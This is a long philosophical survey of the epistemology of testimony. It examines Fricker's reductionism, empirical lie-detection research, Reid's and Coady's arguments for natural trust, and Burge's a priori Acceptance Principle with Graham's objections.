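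A reductionist could point out that the child does have some evidence. She has heard her mother say that dinner is ready or that the bath is hot, and has found out for herself that her mother was right. But this record covers only household matters, and a three-year-old probably could not infer from it whether her mother is reliable on other subjects.

In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker says that children at a certain stage plausibly have what she calls simple trust. They believe whatever they understand someone to be seriously asserting, because they do not yet grasp that what they are told might be false. A child at this stage cannot defend her belief, even by saying with full understanding that someone told her so, and so on Fricker's own conception of knowledge the child does not gain knowledge from her mother's testimony.

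Fricker asks in a note whether this is unkind to children, and gives two answers. Developmental psychologists have told her that children learn to lie remarkably early, so they may soon understand that a speaker can say something false. She also suggests that people who find her theory too demanding may really be objecting to the idea that knowledge requires justification. If the first answer is right, the period of simple trust is shorter, but the child may still have no evidence about her mother when it ends. The second answer makes the disagreement about knowledge in general rather than testimony, and many philosophers would accept that a child can have knowledge without justification.

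The Stanford entry attributes a more generous position to Fricker's 1995 review. On this view, adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told, but children who are still developing may believe it as long as they have no reason not to. This gives the intuitively right result about the three-year-old, but it makes the theory a hybrid. If a child can be justified without evidence of reliability, the need for such evidence cannot follow simply from the nature of testimony or justification. Fricker has to explain why people come to need it as they grow up.

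Fricker could explain why adults must assess speakers even if young children need not. Adults know that speakers lie and make mistakes, and she thinks that anyone who knows this cannot reasonably go on believing people without assessing them. A non-reductionist can reply that knowing that people sometimes lie is different from having a reason to think that this person is lying. So the child objection succeeds against a requirement that applies to every listener, but it leaves open what adults need to be justified in believing a speaker.

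### How well people detect lies

Some critics accept that adults have reasons of the kind Fricker describes, but argue that these reasons are too weak. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people watch, hear or read statements and say which ones are lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents with 24,483 judges, who worked in real time without special aids or training. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

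People do have some ability to detect lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* reports that the average judge scores above chance by about 0.4 of the standard deviation between judges, a larger effect than many in social psychology. But this is of little practical help, since four extra correct answers in a hundred would hardly justify anyone's claim to be able to tell when people are lying. According to the National Communication Association, police officers do no better than college students, and training in nonverbal communication makes little difference.

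According to *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig, 2011), a common explanation in the literature is that people have a false stereotype of how liars behave. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) gives the example of nervousness. People expect liars to fidget and look away, but neither seems related to lying. Some signs are real, such as a higher-pitched voice and fewer details, but they are slight, vary between speakers, and are often absent. Honest people sometimes show them too.

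Michaelian uses these results against Fricker. He accepts that people monitor speakers for signs of dishonesty, but thinks they do it so badly that they would do about as well to assume that everyone is honest. The relevant measure is how often a speaker is honest when the listener judges him to be, not the overall accuracy rate, because a listener who judges that someone is lying does not come to believe the statement. Bayes's theorem gives this measure from the proportion of all statements that are honest, the rate at which the listener accepts honest statements, and the rate at which he accepts lies.

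Michaelian takes the two acceptance rates from experiments by Timothy Levine and colleagues, in which people accepted about 78% of honest statements and about 65% of lies. A listener who trusts blindly accepts everything, so the proportion of honest statements among those she accepts is the same as among those she hears. The results are:

| Honest statements among all those heard | Among those a monitoring listener accepts | Among those a blindly trusting listener accepts |
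|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 70% | 74% | 70% |
| 90% | 92% | 90% |

The monitoring listener does slightly better on this measure, but she also loses a lot of true information. Out of 90 honest statements and 10 lies, she would accept about 70 of the honest statements and six or seven of the lies. Compared with the blindly trusting listener, she avoids three or four lies and misses about 20 honest statements.

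Both listeners do well only if most people are honest. There is little evidence about how honest people are. Michaelian cites an early study that found that people lie quite often, and a later one in which people reported telling one or two lies a day. Further research suggests that a few people tell many lies while most tell few.

Michaelian concludes that if honesty is common enough, beliefs from testimony are reliable and therefore justified. But he thinks they usually fall short of knowledge at first, because knowledge also requires sensitivity, meaning that the listener would not have believed the statement if it had been false. A traveller who cannot tell liars from honest people would have believed the stranger either way. In *Against Credibility*, Shieber (2012) also argues that the evidence about how speakers and listeners interact makes it untenable to require listeners to monitor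 credibility.

Defenders of local reductionism reply that these experiments remove most of the evidence people normally use. The judges often have only the speaker's words and manner to assess. They usually cannot ask anyone else or check a document, and may know nothing about the speaker's motives. The experiments therefore test the part of Fricker's account that relies on manner, but provide little evidence about background knowledge of people and situations.

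Research by Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002), which Michaelian describes, partly supports this reply by showing that people use evidence that laboratory tasks leave out. The researchers collected people's accounts of discovering lies outside the laboratory. Information from third parties played a part in just over half the cases, physical evidence in almost a third, and the speaker's behaviour in about 11%. The speaker's behaviour was enough by itself in only about 2%.

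However, they mostly used it later. Fewer than 15% of the lies came to light as the speaker was telling them, and only about 2% came to light through prior knowledge. Michaelian therefore suggests that a belief taken from testimony can become knowledge some time after the listener forms it, once she would probably have found out about any lie. This might apply to what a colleague says about an important project, but it is unlikely to apply to the stranger who says she grew up in Spokane, if the listener never meets her again.

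The study covers only lies that people eventually discovered, so it misses those they avoided by choosing whom to ask. This limitation favours Fricker. If the traveller walks past a man touting for a rival hotel and asks a shopkeeper instead, her background knowledge has protected her, but she has no lie to report.

The lie-detection results also concern only sincerity. Michaelian grants, for the sake of argument, that people judge competence well, and the experiments do not count against the traveller's inference that a stranger with a suitcase knows the streets poorly. But if she can hardly tell from the stranger's manner whether he is lying, her best reason for thinking him sincere is that people seldom lie when a visitor asks the way. Fricker can accept this, since she already bases the default of sincerity on the fact that nearly all apparently sincere statements are sincere. The traveller's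 judgement about his honesty then rests mainly on a generalisation about people, which she needs some reason to believe, and only slightly on what she has noticed about him.

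## Trust built into human nature and language: Reid and Coady

Under local reductionism, the traveller relies on the generalisation that people seldom lie to a visitor who asks the way, and needs some reason to believe it. Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764), held that people need no such reason before they trust one another, because they naturally expect others to tell the truth. Coady, in his 1992 book, argued that the connection between testimony and truth comes from language itself. If a community's reports never matched the facts, he argued, outsiders could not understand them or even recognise them as reports.

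### Veracity and credulity

Reid sets out his view in a chapter in *The Philosophy of Reid* that starts from a puzzle about words. A child learns from experience what people have meant by "bread", but experience covers only the past, and people are free to use the word differently tomorrow. She still expects them to go on as before. They have not promised to, and a promise would not help, because she would have to assume that they meant its words in the usual way. Reid remarks that nobody sensible takes "a man's own word for his honesty". He concludes that the expectation belongs to human nature and does not come from experience, reasoning or agreement.

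He explains it by two matching tendencies, which he thought God had given people so that they could learn from one another:

- The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth and to use words to convey one's real thoughts.
- The principle of credulity is a tendency to trust that others are truthful and to believe what they say.

Reid says that even the greatest liars tell a hundred truths for every lie. In his view, telling the truth needs no motive, whereas lying is like taking medicine, which people do only for the sake of something else. He denies that truthfulness depends on moral or prudential reasons, because children tell the truth before they understand such reasons and he notices no such motive in himself on ordinary occasions. His claim that young children never lie is too strong, since psychologists told Fricker that children start lying early. But he needs only the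 weaker claim that telling the truth comes more easily than lying.

The principle of veracity concerns only sincerity, or whether the stranger says what he thinks. He may be sincere and still be wrong about the hotel. To account for competence, Reid also needs the claim, which he accepted, that people's senses and memories are mostly reliable.

### The argument from children

Reid's main argument against Hume's account of trust is about how trust changes with age:

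1. If trust in testimony came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they grew.
2. Small children would then trust least, and the most experienced adults would trust most.
3. In fact small children trust most, and experience makes them more careful.
4. So trust in testimony does not come from reasoning and experience.

Reid also imagines a listener with no inclination to believe or disbelieve what she is told. She would give a statement no more weight than a dream, which may also happen to be true. A child like that could not be taught anything.

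The first premise is doubtful. Suppose a child has checked eight statements by her parents and found them all true. Laplace's rule gives her a probability of 0.9 that the next one is true. An adult who has checked 100 statements by all sorts of people and found 70 of them true gets about 0.7. The adult has more experience but less trust, although both have reasoned as a Humean would recommend.

Reid's case is stronger for a child's first beliefs, because the child has no record of speakers' accuracy to reason from. Alvin Plantinga makes this point in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, using the example of a five-year-old whose father tells him that Australia occupies a whole continent. The boy could perhaps reason from his father's past accuracy, but he could not have acquired his first beliefs from testimony that way.

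Psychologists have since found that young children are choosier about whom they believe than Reid supposed. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Adler cites a review by Paul Harris and Kathleen Corriveau, who report that young children track their informants' reliability and pay attention to their cultural standing. Adler thinks this casts doubt on Reid's picture of highly credulous children. It does count against Reid's claim that children's credulity has no limits until they meet with deceit. But a child can keep track of who has been wrong and still start by trusting everyone. Reid's view would be damaged more if children refused to believe new informants until those informants had proved reliable.

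Reid leaves adults a fairly modest default. He says that as people grow up, reason teaches them to reject some testimony and gives them grounds for relying on the rest. When several witnesses of good character agree, have nothing to gain and could not have planned their story together, their testimony may be irresistible. He calls the natural authority of testimony "very inconsiderable" by comparison. If he is right, the traveller may lean towards believing the stranger without any evidence about him, but she would need evidence to be as confident as people often are.

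### From natural trust to a right to trust

Everything so far concerns how people come to trust, and a reductionist could accept all of it. James Van Cleve, a reductionist, agrees that children go through a phase of believing nearly everything they hear. He says these beliefs are justified only pragmatically, because they are useful to children, and that children have no epistemic justification for them. Quick, unreflective trust also doesn't show that a listener has no reasons. Stephen Schiffer points out that a belief is based on the other beliefs that sustain it, even if the listener hasn't gone through them one by one.

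Reid therefore needs a further premise to get from natural trust to entitlement, and one candidate is theological. Derek Brookes, who edited the 1997 critical edition of Reid's *Inquiry*, calls Reid's outlook "Providential Naturalism". On this view, God designed the human faculties partly to give people true beliefs. If credulity is one of these faculties, someone who believes what she hears is using it as God intended. Later writers have looked for evolutionary or social explanations that could link natural trust to entitlement without appealing to God.

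Reid's other argument, which does not depend on theology, is that nobody can show that a faculty is reliable without relying on some faculty. Tests of eyesight, for instance, require someone to look at the results. Descartes tried to justify trust in the human faculties by proving that a good God had created them, but he had to trust his own reasoning to give the proof. Reid saw no good reason to demand prior proof that perception is reliable if reasoning needs no such proof. A Reidian can extend the point to testimony by arguing that, since the traveller trusts her eyes without first establishing that they work, she should not have to establish that the stranger is reliable before trusting him.

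Reid uses a similar argument against Hume. The two agree that no reasoning can prove that the future will resemble the past. Reid attributes our expectation that it will to another instinct, the inductive principle, which is also unlimited in infancy. It makes a burnt child avoid fire and run away from the surgeon who inoculated him. Hume's inference from past reports to the next one depends on this instinct, so Hume can hardly reject credulity just because it is instinctive. He could still say that one unproved instinct is better than two, especially if induction alone can support our trust in testimony.

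The argument needs some limit, because people have natural tendencies that nobody should rely on, such as many people's readiness to believe flattering things about themselves. Reid can say that credulity is different because speakers have a matching tendency to tell the truth, while nothing similar makes flattering thoughts true. But then the right to trust depends on speakers' veracity as well as listeners' credulity, and we need evidence to know how truthful people are.

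Non-reductionists disagree about whether to accept this consequence. Plantinga holds that testimony counts as evidence only because human beings are designed to trust one another in surroundings where speakers generally tell the truth. Graham holds that testimony necessarily gives a listener some justification, even in possible worlds where speakers are unreliable. Plantinga's view better explains why trust is worth having, but it makes the traveller's entitlement depend on facts she may not know.

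### Is hearing like seeing?

Reid compares understanding speech with what he calls acquired perception. A jeweller can see that a diamond is genuine, and a sailor can see that a ship is about five hundred tons. Both have learned what certain appearances signify and now go straight from the sign to the belief. Someone who has learned a language likewise goes straight from hearing certain sounds to believing that there was a battle at Pharsalia.

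In *Liberal Fundamentalism and its Rivals*, Graham defends a principle for testimony that parallels the default many philosophers accept for perception. If a listener seems to understand someone presenting a statement as true, and this leads her in the normal way to believe it, her belief has some justification, though perhaps not enough to be justified overall.

Testimony differs from perception in that speakers can lie. Reid himself remarked that nature never lies to us, although we often misread it. Faulkner argues that testimony should face stricter demands than perception because speakers are free to deceive. Graham replies that if free choices are unpredictable, a reductionist has no good grounds for expecting honesty either, and if they are predictable, speakers can be as dependable as physical objects. Green adds that people can also deceive our senses, for instance by fixing a picture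 to the end of a telescope. These replies show that human freedom is not enough to separate testimony from perception. Still, a man touting for a rival hotel has a motive to mislead the traveller, whereas whoever put up a street sign normally has none.

Audi also points out that the traveller can check the stranger's statement by walking down the road, but cannot check her perception without using perception. It could therefore be reasonable to ask for independent support for testimony but not for perception. Graham answers that one source can correct another without being its foundation. Testimony can also correct perception, as when the factory superintendent mentioned the red lamps. This is a good answer to the argument that testimony must rest on perception because perception can defeat it. It is a weaker answer to Audi, whose point is that testimony can be checked independently. But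 one person can directly carry out very few of these checks, which is a difficulty for reductionists.

Reid acknowledged a difference between testimony and the senses. In 1785 he wrote that someone who believes testimony relies on another person's authority, but that we have no such authority for believing our senses.

### Coady's Martians

Reid also thought that language depends on veracity, because without it people's words would not be signs of their thoughts. Charles Pigden, in *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony*, says that Reid is the philosopher whose position is closest to Coady's. Coady takes up the connection with language to argue against Hume's claim that only experience connects testimony with reality. Coady says that if Hume were right, people might have discovered that testimony did not match reality at all.

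To show that nobody could discover this, Coady imagines visitors observing a community of Martians. The Martians seem to have names for things, but whenever they seem to report on something out of sight, the visitors can see that what they say is false. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If only experience connects reports with facts, observers could discover a community whose reports never match the facts.
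2. To discover this, they would have to recognise certain utterances as reports and know what they mean.
3. Observers can do that only if the utterances fit, often enough, the situations they are supposed to be about.
4. In the imagined community they never fit.
5. So observers could not discover such a community, and it is not true that only experience connects reports with facts.

Suppose the visitors decide that "kar" means stone, because the Martians use it when handling stones. A Martian comes back from a valley and says what seems to mean "There are stones in the valley", but there are none. The same thing happens every time. If the Martians say the sentence exactly when the valley is empty, the visitors would do better to translate it as "There are no stones in the valley", and the Martians turn out to be truthful. If they say it whether or not there are stones, the visitors have no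 reason to think it is about the valley, since it might be a greeting or a line from a song.

Lipton describes this as a transcendental argument, an argument from something we clearly have, in this case a public language, to what must be true for it to be possible. Coady draws on Donald Davidson, who held that interpreters must assume that a speaker's beliefs are mostly like their own and mostly true.

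### How much truth does a language need?

The argument is convincing about a community whose reports never match the facts, but it is much less clear that it shows most reports must be true. Suppose the hotel could be in any of twenty places and speakers give the right one 30% of the time, with their mistakes spread over the others. That is six times the rate expected from guessing, so an outsider who kept a record could work out what their directions meant. But a traveller who believed them would be wrong 70% of the time.

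Hume might also accept that reporting could not survive without a good deal of truth. Adler compares this to private swimming pools, which people would not go on building without considerable wealth, even though no one can deduce from the idea of a private pool that its owner is wealthy. Similarly, people would probably stop listening to reports if they were usually false, but we could still learn from experience that they are usually true.

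A further difficulty is that the truths needed for interpretation are rarely the ones people tell each other. Davidson's argument best supports beliefs so obvious that nobody mentions them, such as that there is an earth. Speakers usually try to be informative, and Adler points out that informative statements are riskier. The stranger, for example, tells the traveller about a hotel she cannot see rather than telling her that she is standing in a street.

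According to Pigden, Coady himself concludes that communication requires people to be truthful and to agree about what is evident and observable, but not about theoretical or occult matters. Pigden imagines a community that always lies to outsiders about its religion. Anthropologists would understand the lies, and would also understand the real beliefs if they later discovered them, although those might be false too. Graham describes people who are honest and understand one another, but whose senses or memories fail so badly that most of their beliefs about anything beyond their immediate surroundings are false. Both communities have a working language, even though Pigden's lies about religion and Graham's is wrong about so much that its members couldn't give useful directions to a hotel round the corner.

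Pigden also argues that even reports about observable things could all be false. He imagines brains in vats, wired since birth to a shared computer simulation. One tells another that a nearby tree has fruit, and the other "goes" there and seems to find it. They can teach each other a language, yet there is no tree. They could learn this if the scientist in charge connected them to the real world. However, the example does not favour perception over testimony, because the brains' reports match what their senses seem to show, and both are wrong for the same reason.

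Truth also matters more for learning a language than for using it afterwards. A man could learn English from honest parents, speak honestly until he was twenty and then lie to every visitor he met. The visitors would still understand him, since he couldn't deceive them otherwise. A whole town could do the same for a while. Its children would learn to talk without trouble as long as the adults lied only to visitors, but not if the adults lied to the children about everything.

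Even if most reports in a city are true, a particular stranger's report may not be. Suppose 950 of the city's 1,000 residents always give honest, correct directions and 50 always lie. If a traveller is equally likely to meet any of them, she has a 95% chance of hearing the truth. But if 40 of the liars wait outside the station, where only 40 honest residents pass by, her chance there is 50%, even though nothing about the language has changed.

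### What Coady can say in reply

Coady can say that his argument rules out treating testimony as worthless until someone proves otherwise, since anyone who asks for the proof already understands a language and so belongs to a community that speaks truly about many things. Doubts about testimony would then have to concern particular speakers or subjects. He does not have to show that every statement is probably true. He could add that the same holds for perception, since people trust their eyes until something seems wrong, even though the general reliability of eyesight does not guarantee that every glance is accurate. The liars outside the station are a reason to make the default defeasible, and Coady agrees that it should be.

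He can also respond to the hotel example. People learn words like "road" and "three" from things in front of them, and use the same words for things out of sight. Someone who is usually right about what he sees probably has good eyes, and if his memory is also normal, he will still usually be right about it once it is out of sight. Graham's community is possible, but only with an unusual failure of perception or memory. This is a good reason to expect sincere local directions to be accurate. But the argument relies on what we know about human senses and memory, so it goes beyond what the existence of a language can guarantee. It also gives little support to reports about ancient history or religion.

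If the argument succeeds, reductionists may be able to use it too. Shogenji holds that the experience that teaches a child what words mean also supports the speakers' credibility, as with the learner who works out "amer". If Coady is right that nobody could interpret generally unreliable speakers, then anyone who can understand the stranger's directions already has this kind of support.

Graham and Plantinga avoid this result by rejecting Coady's claim that interpretation requires general reliability. Coady could keep the claim and reply that a three-year-old who learned her mother's words this way has never considered what those lessons imply about her mother's reliability.

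## Burge's argument from the nature of reason

Reid and Coady both rely on facts about people. Reid needs speakers who are naturally truthful, and Coady needs speakers with normal senses and memories before he can conclude much about a hotel that is out of sight. Burge wanted a default entitlement that does not depend on such facts. In "Content Preservation" (1993), he argued that only a rational being can make an intelligible statement and that rational beings are a source of truth, so a listener who understands a statement may believe it unless something counts against it. If he is right, the traveller needs no information about human nature or this city. Graham points out that the argument would work equally well if she had stopped a Martian or an intelligent blob.

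### Three claims

According to the Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept a proposition if she understands it and someone presents it as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. People present things as true when they assert, report or confirm them, but not when they guess or make suggestions. Burge also excludes what a speaker merely implies. Suppose the traveller asks whether the hotel is any good and the stranger replies that it is close to the station. The principle entitles her to believe that the hotel is close to the station, but not that it is bad.

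Graham finds three separate claims in Burge's paper:

1. The Acceptance Principle is true.
2. It is necessarily true, and its basis lies in the nature of reason, not in experience.
3. Some of the beliefs people gain through it are themselves warranted independently of the senses.

Philosophers call a warrant "a priori" if none of its force comes from sense experience, and "empirical" if some of it does. Most people have an a priori warrant for believing that 5 + 7 = 12, and an empirical warrant for believing that a car needs a wash.

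One can accept the first claim and reject the second. Goldman, for example, thinks philosophers can work out by reflection that justified beliefs come from reliable processes, but that psychologists have to discover which processes are reliable. On his view, the Acceptance Principle could be true only as a matter of fact. Graham compares this to morality, where many people agree that killing is wrong without accepting Kant's attempt to derive moral rules from the nature of reason. The second claim does not imply the third either. A principle about when to trust one's eyes might be a priori, but every belief formed by following it would still depend on eyesight.

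Burge supports the first claim mainly by reflecting on what people do. Children, and often adults, have no reason to reject what others tell them, and they accept it instinctively without using the principle as a premise. This is close to Reid's appeal to childhood and has the same weakness, since a reductionist can agree that people do this and still ask what entitles them to. The argument from reason is Burge's explanation of why the principle holds. If it succeeded, it would also give reductionists a reason to accept the principle.

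### Normal conditions

The argument relies on Burge's general account of warrant, which starts from the idea that we can judge anything with a function by whether it has fulfilled that function this time, whether it is working as well as it can in the circumstances, and whether it is reliable overall. A healthy tick, for example, may search for blood as well as it can and still not find any.

Burge holds that the function of our belief-forming capacities is to produce true beliefs. A warranted belief can be false, so warrant cannot require these capacities to succeed every time. But warrant is supposed to be a good route to the truth, and malfunctioning capacities do not provide it. He concludes that a belief is warranted when the capacity that produced it is working normally on that occasion and is reliable overall. The traveller's capacity for understanding and accepting statements must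 meet this standard, but she does not have to show that it does.

No capacity is reliable everywhere, so Burge requires reliability only in normal conditions. We judge a heart, for example, by how it pumps inside an animal, not outside one. Burge says little about what makes conditions normal, but Graham takes them to be the conditions that explain how a capacity was formed, which need not be common. For understanding speech, they include the circumstances in which human language evolved and those in which the individual learned to talk.

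People can leave normal conditions without noticing. Suppose a traveller who grew up among truthful speakers arrives in the city where most of the liars wait outside the station, and asks someone there for directions. On Burge's account she is still entitled to believe the answer, because her capacities are working normally and she has no sign that anything is wrong. She would lose the entitlement if someone warned her about the liars. Burge says the same about a brain in a vat that only seems to hear people talking.

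This fits the view many philosophers hold about perception, that someone taken in by a perfect illusion has not reasoned badly. But it also means that a listener's entitlement is a poor guide to her actual chance of being right. The traveller has a 50% chance of hearing the truth outside the station and about a 99% chance in the rest of the city, but her default entitlement is the same in both places.

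### From intelligibility to truth

The main argument has two steps:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.

Coady argued from a shared language to the truth of many of a community's reports. Burge argues from a single statement to the rationality of whoever made it. His reason for the first step is that nothing can express a proposition unless it has beliefs and intentions, or is connected to something that does. And nothing has beliefs and intentions unless it mostly follows norms of reason when it gathers information, draws conclusions and acts. The sign can mislead, as it would if the wind happened to carve something like a sentence in the sand. (Burge also wrote about what computers produce, which a later section discusses.)

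The second step has to cover both competence and sincerity. Rational beings perceive, remember, reason and correct their mistakes, so Burge takes their beliefs to be mostly true in normal conditions. He adds that a rational person would not make assertions about matters where she lacks competence. He also thinks a speaker's rationality is a sign that she is sincere, which is the hardest part of the argument to accept. Graham admits that for a long time he could not see why rational beings should say what is true, even if most of their beliefs are true.

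### Rational lying

The man touting for a rival hotel does not seem irrational when he sends the traveller the wrong way to get her business. *Conspiracies and Lyes* (1998) holds that testimony differs fundamentally from both perception and memory because lying can be rational, and bases a sceptical argument on this difference. Batoon, in *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door*, calls this the rational deception objection. He replies that it is never rational to assert a lie, and traces this reply back to Kant's prohibition on lying.

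Burge accepts that a lie can be rational, all things considered, when it serves the liar's interests. But he thinks that one of reason's primary functions is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests, which he calls its transpersonal function. Lying for personal gain therefore creates a "disunity among functions of reason", because the lie serves the speaker's practical aims but goes against the transpersonal function. Burge thinks a listener may presume that a generally rational speaker is not compromising his rationality in this way, unless there are special grounds for suspicion.

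Graham reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If a capacity has a function, it reliably fulfils that function when it is working normally in normal conditions.
2. If it has two functions, it reliably fulfils both.
3. Reason has a practical function and the function of presenting truth to others.
4. Lying goes against the second of these functions.
5. So a rational speaker who is functioning normally in normal conditions is reliably sincere.

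These steps are supposed to explain why the traveller is entitled to believe the stranger, even if she has never gone through them or thought about reason or its functions.

### Graham's three doubts

Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle and, for the sake of argument, Burge's general account of warrant. He also agrees that speakers are reliably sincere in normal conditions, but he doubts that this follows from the nature of reason.

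Graham's first doubt is about premise 1, because some things do not fulfil their functions reliably. The function of a sperm is to fertilise an egg, but hardly any sperm do. An animal's colouring may have the function of hiding it from predators even if most of these animals get eaten. A rabbit's danger detector may go off far more often when there is no danger than when there is. In each case, occasional success is enough to explain why the feature exists. Graham calls such things effective but not reliable, like a baseball player whom any team would want although he gets a hit in only 35% of his attempts. So even if reason did have the function of presenting truth to others, it would not follow that rational speakers usually tell the truth.

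Burge could reply that these are biological functions, which he distinguishes from the function of representing things accurately. Evolution favours whatever helps an animal survive, whether or not it represents the world accurately. This makes the rabbit a less convincing counterexample. But perception has the function of representing things accurately, and Burge came to think that it can have this function without performing it reliably.

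Graham's second doubt is based on that. In papers from 1997 and 1999, Burge held that perception must be reliable in normal conditions. By 2003 he had concluded that a perceptual system has to get some things right but can be unreliable even in normal conditions. Much of what people tell each other comes from what they have seen, so this matters for testimony too.

Graham explains the problem using Goldman's distinction between two kinds of reliability. Memory is conditionally reliable, meaning that if the beliefs that go into it are mostly true, the beliefs that come out are mostly true. Vision does not start from other beliefs, so if it is reliable, it is unconditionally reliable. Communication, like memory, is conditionally reliable. If speakers sincerely report what they think they have seen but are right only 60% of the time, listeners who understand and believe them will also be right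 only 60% of the time. So even a proof that rational speakers are sincere would not show that most of what they say is true.

Burge acknowledges the difficulty in a postscript published in 2011. He says that reasoning itself must be reliable, but calls it a "complex and deep issue" whether a rational being that relies on perception, and can use reason to correct it, must be reliable too. The second doubt is therefore weakest when a speaker reports something she worked out by reasoning alone, such as a theorem, and much stronger when she says where a hotel is.

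Graham's third doubt is whether reason has a transpersonal function at all. Burge supports the idea with three points, and Graham gives an example of each. The first is that reasons for belief do not depend on what anyone wants. If two scientists are competing for a prize and the experiment supports the second one's theory, the evidence gives them both the same reason to believe that theory. The second is that self-deception is irrational even when it makes someone happier. A wife who talks herself out of believing strong evidence of her husband's affair is in one way irrational, even if this saves her marriage. The third is that people may rely on memory and deduction even when the results are unwelcome. Someone who remembers a legal obligation is still warranted in believing that she has it, even if forgetting would have excused her.

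Graham agrees with all of this, but thinks it shows only that reason should give people true beliefs regardless of their interests. He calls this an impersonal function. A transpersonal function would also require reason to give true beliefs to other people. The losing scientist ought to believe that his rival was right, but it does not follow that he would be irrational to tell a journalist otherwise.

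Belief and assertion differ because assertion is an action. Graham borrows a comparison from David Owens. Someone who believes something against the evidence because it suits her has reasoned badly, but someone who naps instead of walking because she would rather rest has not, because she has acted on the stronger of two practical reasons. A person who has one reason to tell the truth and a stronger one to lie seems to be in the same position as the person who naps.

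A defender of Burge might reply that assertions, unlike naps, express beliefs, and that beliefs are supposed to be true. Graham accepts both points but denies that they make informing others a function of reason. A lie misrepresents what the speaker believes, but the belief itself may still be true and well supported. The tout, for example, can mislead the traveller effectively partly because he knows where her hotel is.

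The third doubt seems the most damaging. The first two are about whether rational speakers reliably present truth to others, and they apply even if reason has that function. If the third is right, a speaker's reason could be working perfectly while he lies, so a listener could not infer his sincerity from his rationality. She might still be entitled to presume that he is sincere, but the entitlement would need another basis. The next section discusses Graham's attempt to find one in human social life.

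### Does it matter where the default comes from?

Some non-reductionists think that a default without an a priori basis is not really a default. Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, argues that accounts based on facts about human societies rely on background information and so become a kind of reductionism. On this view, Burge's argument is the only way to defend non-reductionism.

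This conclusion seems too strong. Reductionism, as the Positive Reasons principle states it, requires the listener herself to have reasons for thinking the speaker reliable. A theorist can hold that facts about a society make trust reliable there without requiring the listener to know those facts. Similarly, eyesight depends on facts about light, but we do not usually think people must understand optics before they may trust what they see. The source of the default still affects its scope, because a default that comes from human institutions may not cover speakers who have no part in them, whereas one that comes from the nature of reason covers every rational speaker.

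Fricker's "Martians and Meetings" (2006) raises a different objection, which according to Malagutti concerns the usefulness of such an abstract account of testimony. This would worry a local reductionist because the traveller knows a good deal about people, cities and hotel touts, and on Fricker's own theory she should use that knowledge to judge the stranger. An entitlement that applies equally to Martians doesn't help her choose between trusting a shopkeeper and trusting a man with a suitcase.

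Burge accepts part of this. He wonders, "with some hyperbole", whether the default is ever the last word for anyone over eleven. He regards it as a starting point for reasoning, which he thinks it could be even if people hardly ever relied on it alone. He also credits Fricker with prompting him to describe his argument as giving the underlying rationale for the Acceptance Principle. His defence of the principle is reasonable, but it leaves the principle a modest role. As Fricker says, adults deciding whether to believe someone usually use what they know about people. The default matters most for small children and in the rare cases where a listener knows nothing relevant about the speaker.

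### Hearing the words

Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, illustrates Burge's third and most surprising claim with the example of Sally, who has worked out that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick. On Burge's original view, Rick can know this a priori, just as Sally does, even though he has not done the calculation and had to hear it from her. Burge thought most people first knew Pythagoras's theorem this way.

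This works only if both parts of Rick's warrant are a priori: his own entitlement to accept what he understands, and whatever warrant Sally has. Suppose Steve tells Rachel that housecats are smaller than koalas. On Burge's original view, Rachel's own entitlement to believe this is a priori, but her knowledge is empirical because Steve's is. *Testimony and A Priori Knowledge* (2012) finds a tension between Burge's claims about a priori warrant and his claims about a priori knowledge, and attributes it to his comparison of testimony with memory.

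Burge limited the claim to statements that people can understand from the meanings of the words alone. To understand "three blocks down this road", the traveller has to see which road the stranger means. So even if the third claim were true, it would not apply to her.

Burge replied to the objection that Rick had to hear Sally by saying that hearing her only triggers his understanding and adds nothing to his warrant. We hear sounds, Burge argued, but do not hear what they mean or that someone is asserting it. He compared hearing words to looking at a diagram during a proof. A student may need the diagram to follow the proof, but her warrant comes from understanding the proof. Memory likewise keeps the earlier steps of an argument available without being one of the premises. He also imagined creatures whose statements pass directly from one mind to another, and thought they could know what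 others had said without relying on perception.

In *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Malmgren (2006) argues that hearing the words is part of the listener's evidence. She reads Burge as holding that a perception can support a belief only if the person can trace the steps between them on reflection, or if the two are about the same things. A belief about what someone said, when based on hearing their words, meets neither condition. But Malmgren points out that many other beliefs clearly rest on perception without meeting either condition. Someone sees that the lights are on in a professor's office and concludes that he is in. Someone else hears wild cries from the local Australian beerhouse and concludes that Australia has won the US Open. The professor's three-year-old daughter could also learn from the lights that he is in, although she could not explain how she reached that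 conclusion.

Malmgren also asks how anyone could know a priori that a statement had been made. If a listener believes that someone has said there are five kangaroos in John's swimming pool, she must have learned this either from a particular occasion or from general considerations. She could know about the occasion only through her senses, and she could not infer from general considerations that anybody had ever said such a thing.

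Graham thinks both arguments miss Burge's position. Burge never says that a perception and a belief must be about the same things. He says that when listeners have to work out what a speaker means from her words and the context, their warrant is nearly always empirical, and he could not say this if he accepted that condition. Graham's reply to the second argument is that Rick learns through understanding that someone has said 65,537 is prime, and learns by sight that the speaker is Sally. He does not have to infer the first from the second.

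Graham seems right about what Burge wrote, but his defence does not show that Rick's hearing adds nothing to his warrant. If Rick's hearing were so poor that he often mistook "seven" for "five", he would be a bad judge of what people had told him, even if he understood English perfectly. The accuracy of his hearing therefore seems to matter to his warrant, and Burge himself eventually concluded something close to this.

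### What Burge gave up and what he kept

By 2011 Burge had abandoned the third claim. Graham explains that Burge came to think a warrant is empirical whenever perception is part of the reliable process that leads to the belief. Human beings understand one another by accurately perceiving sounds or marks, so their warrant for believing what others say is always empirical. Burge calls it "barely empirical", though, because it depends mostly on understanding.

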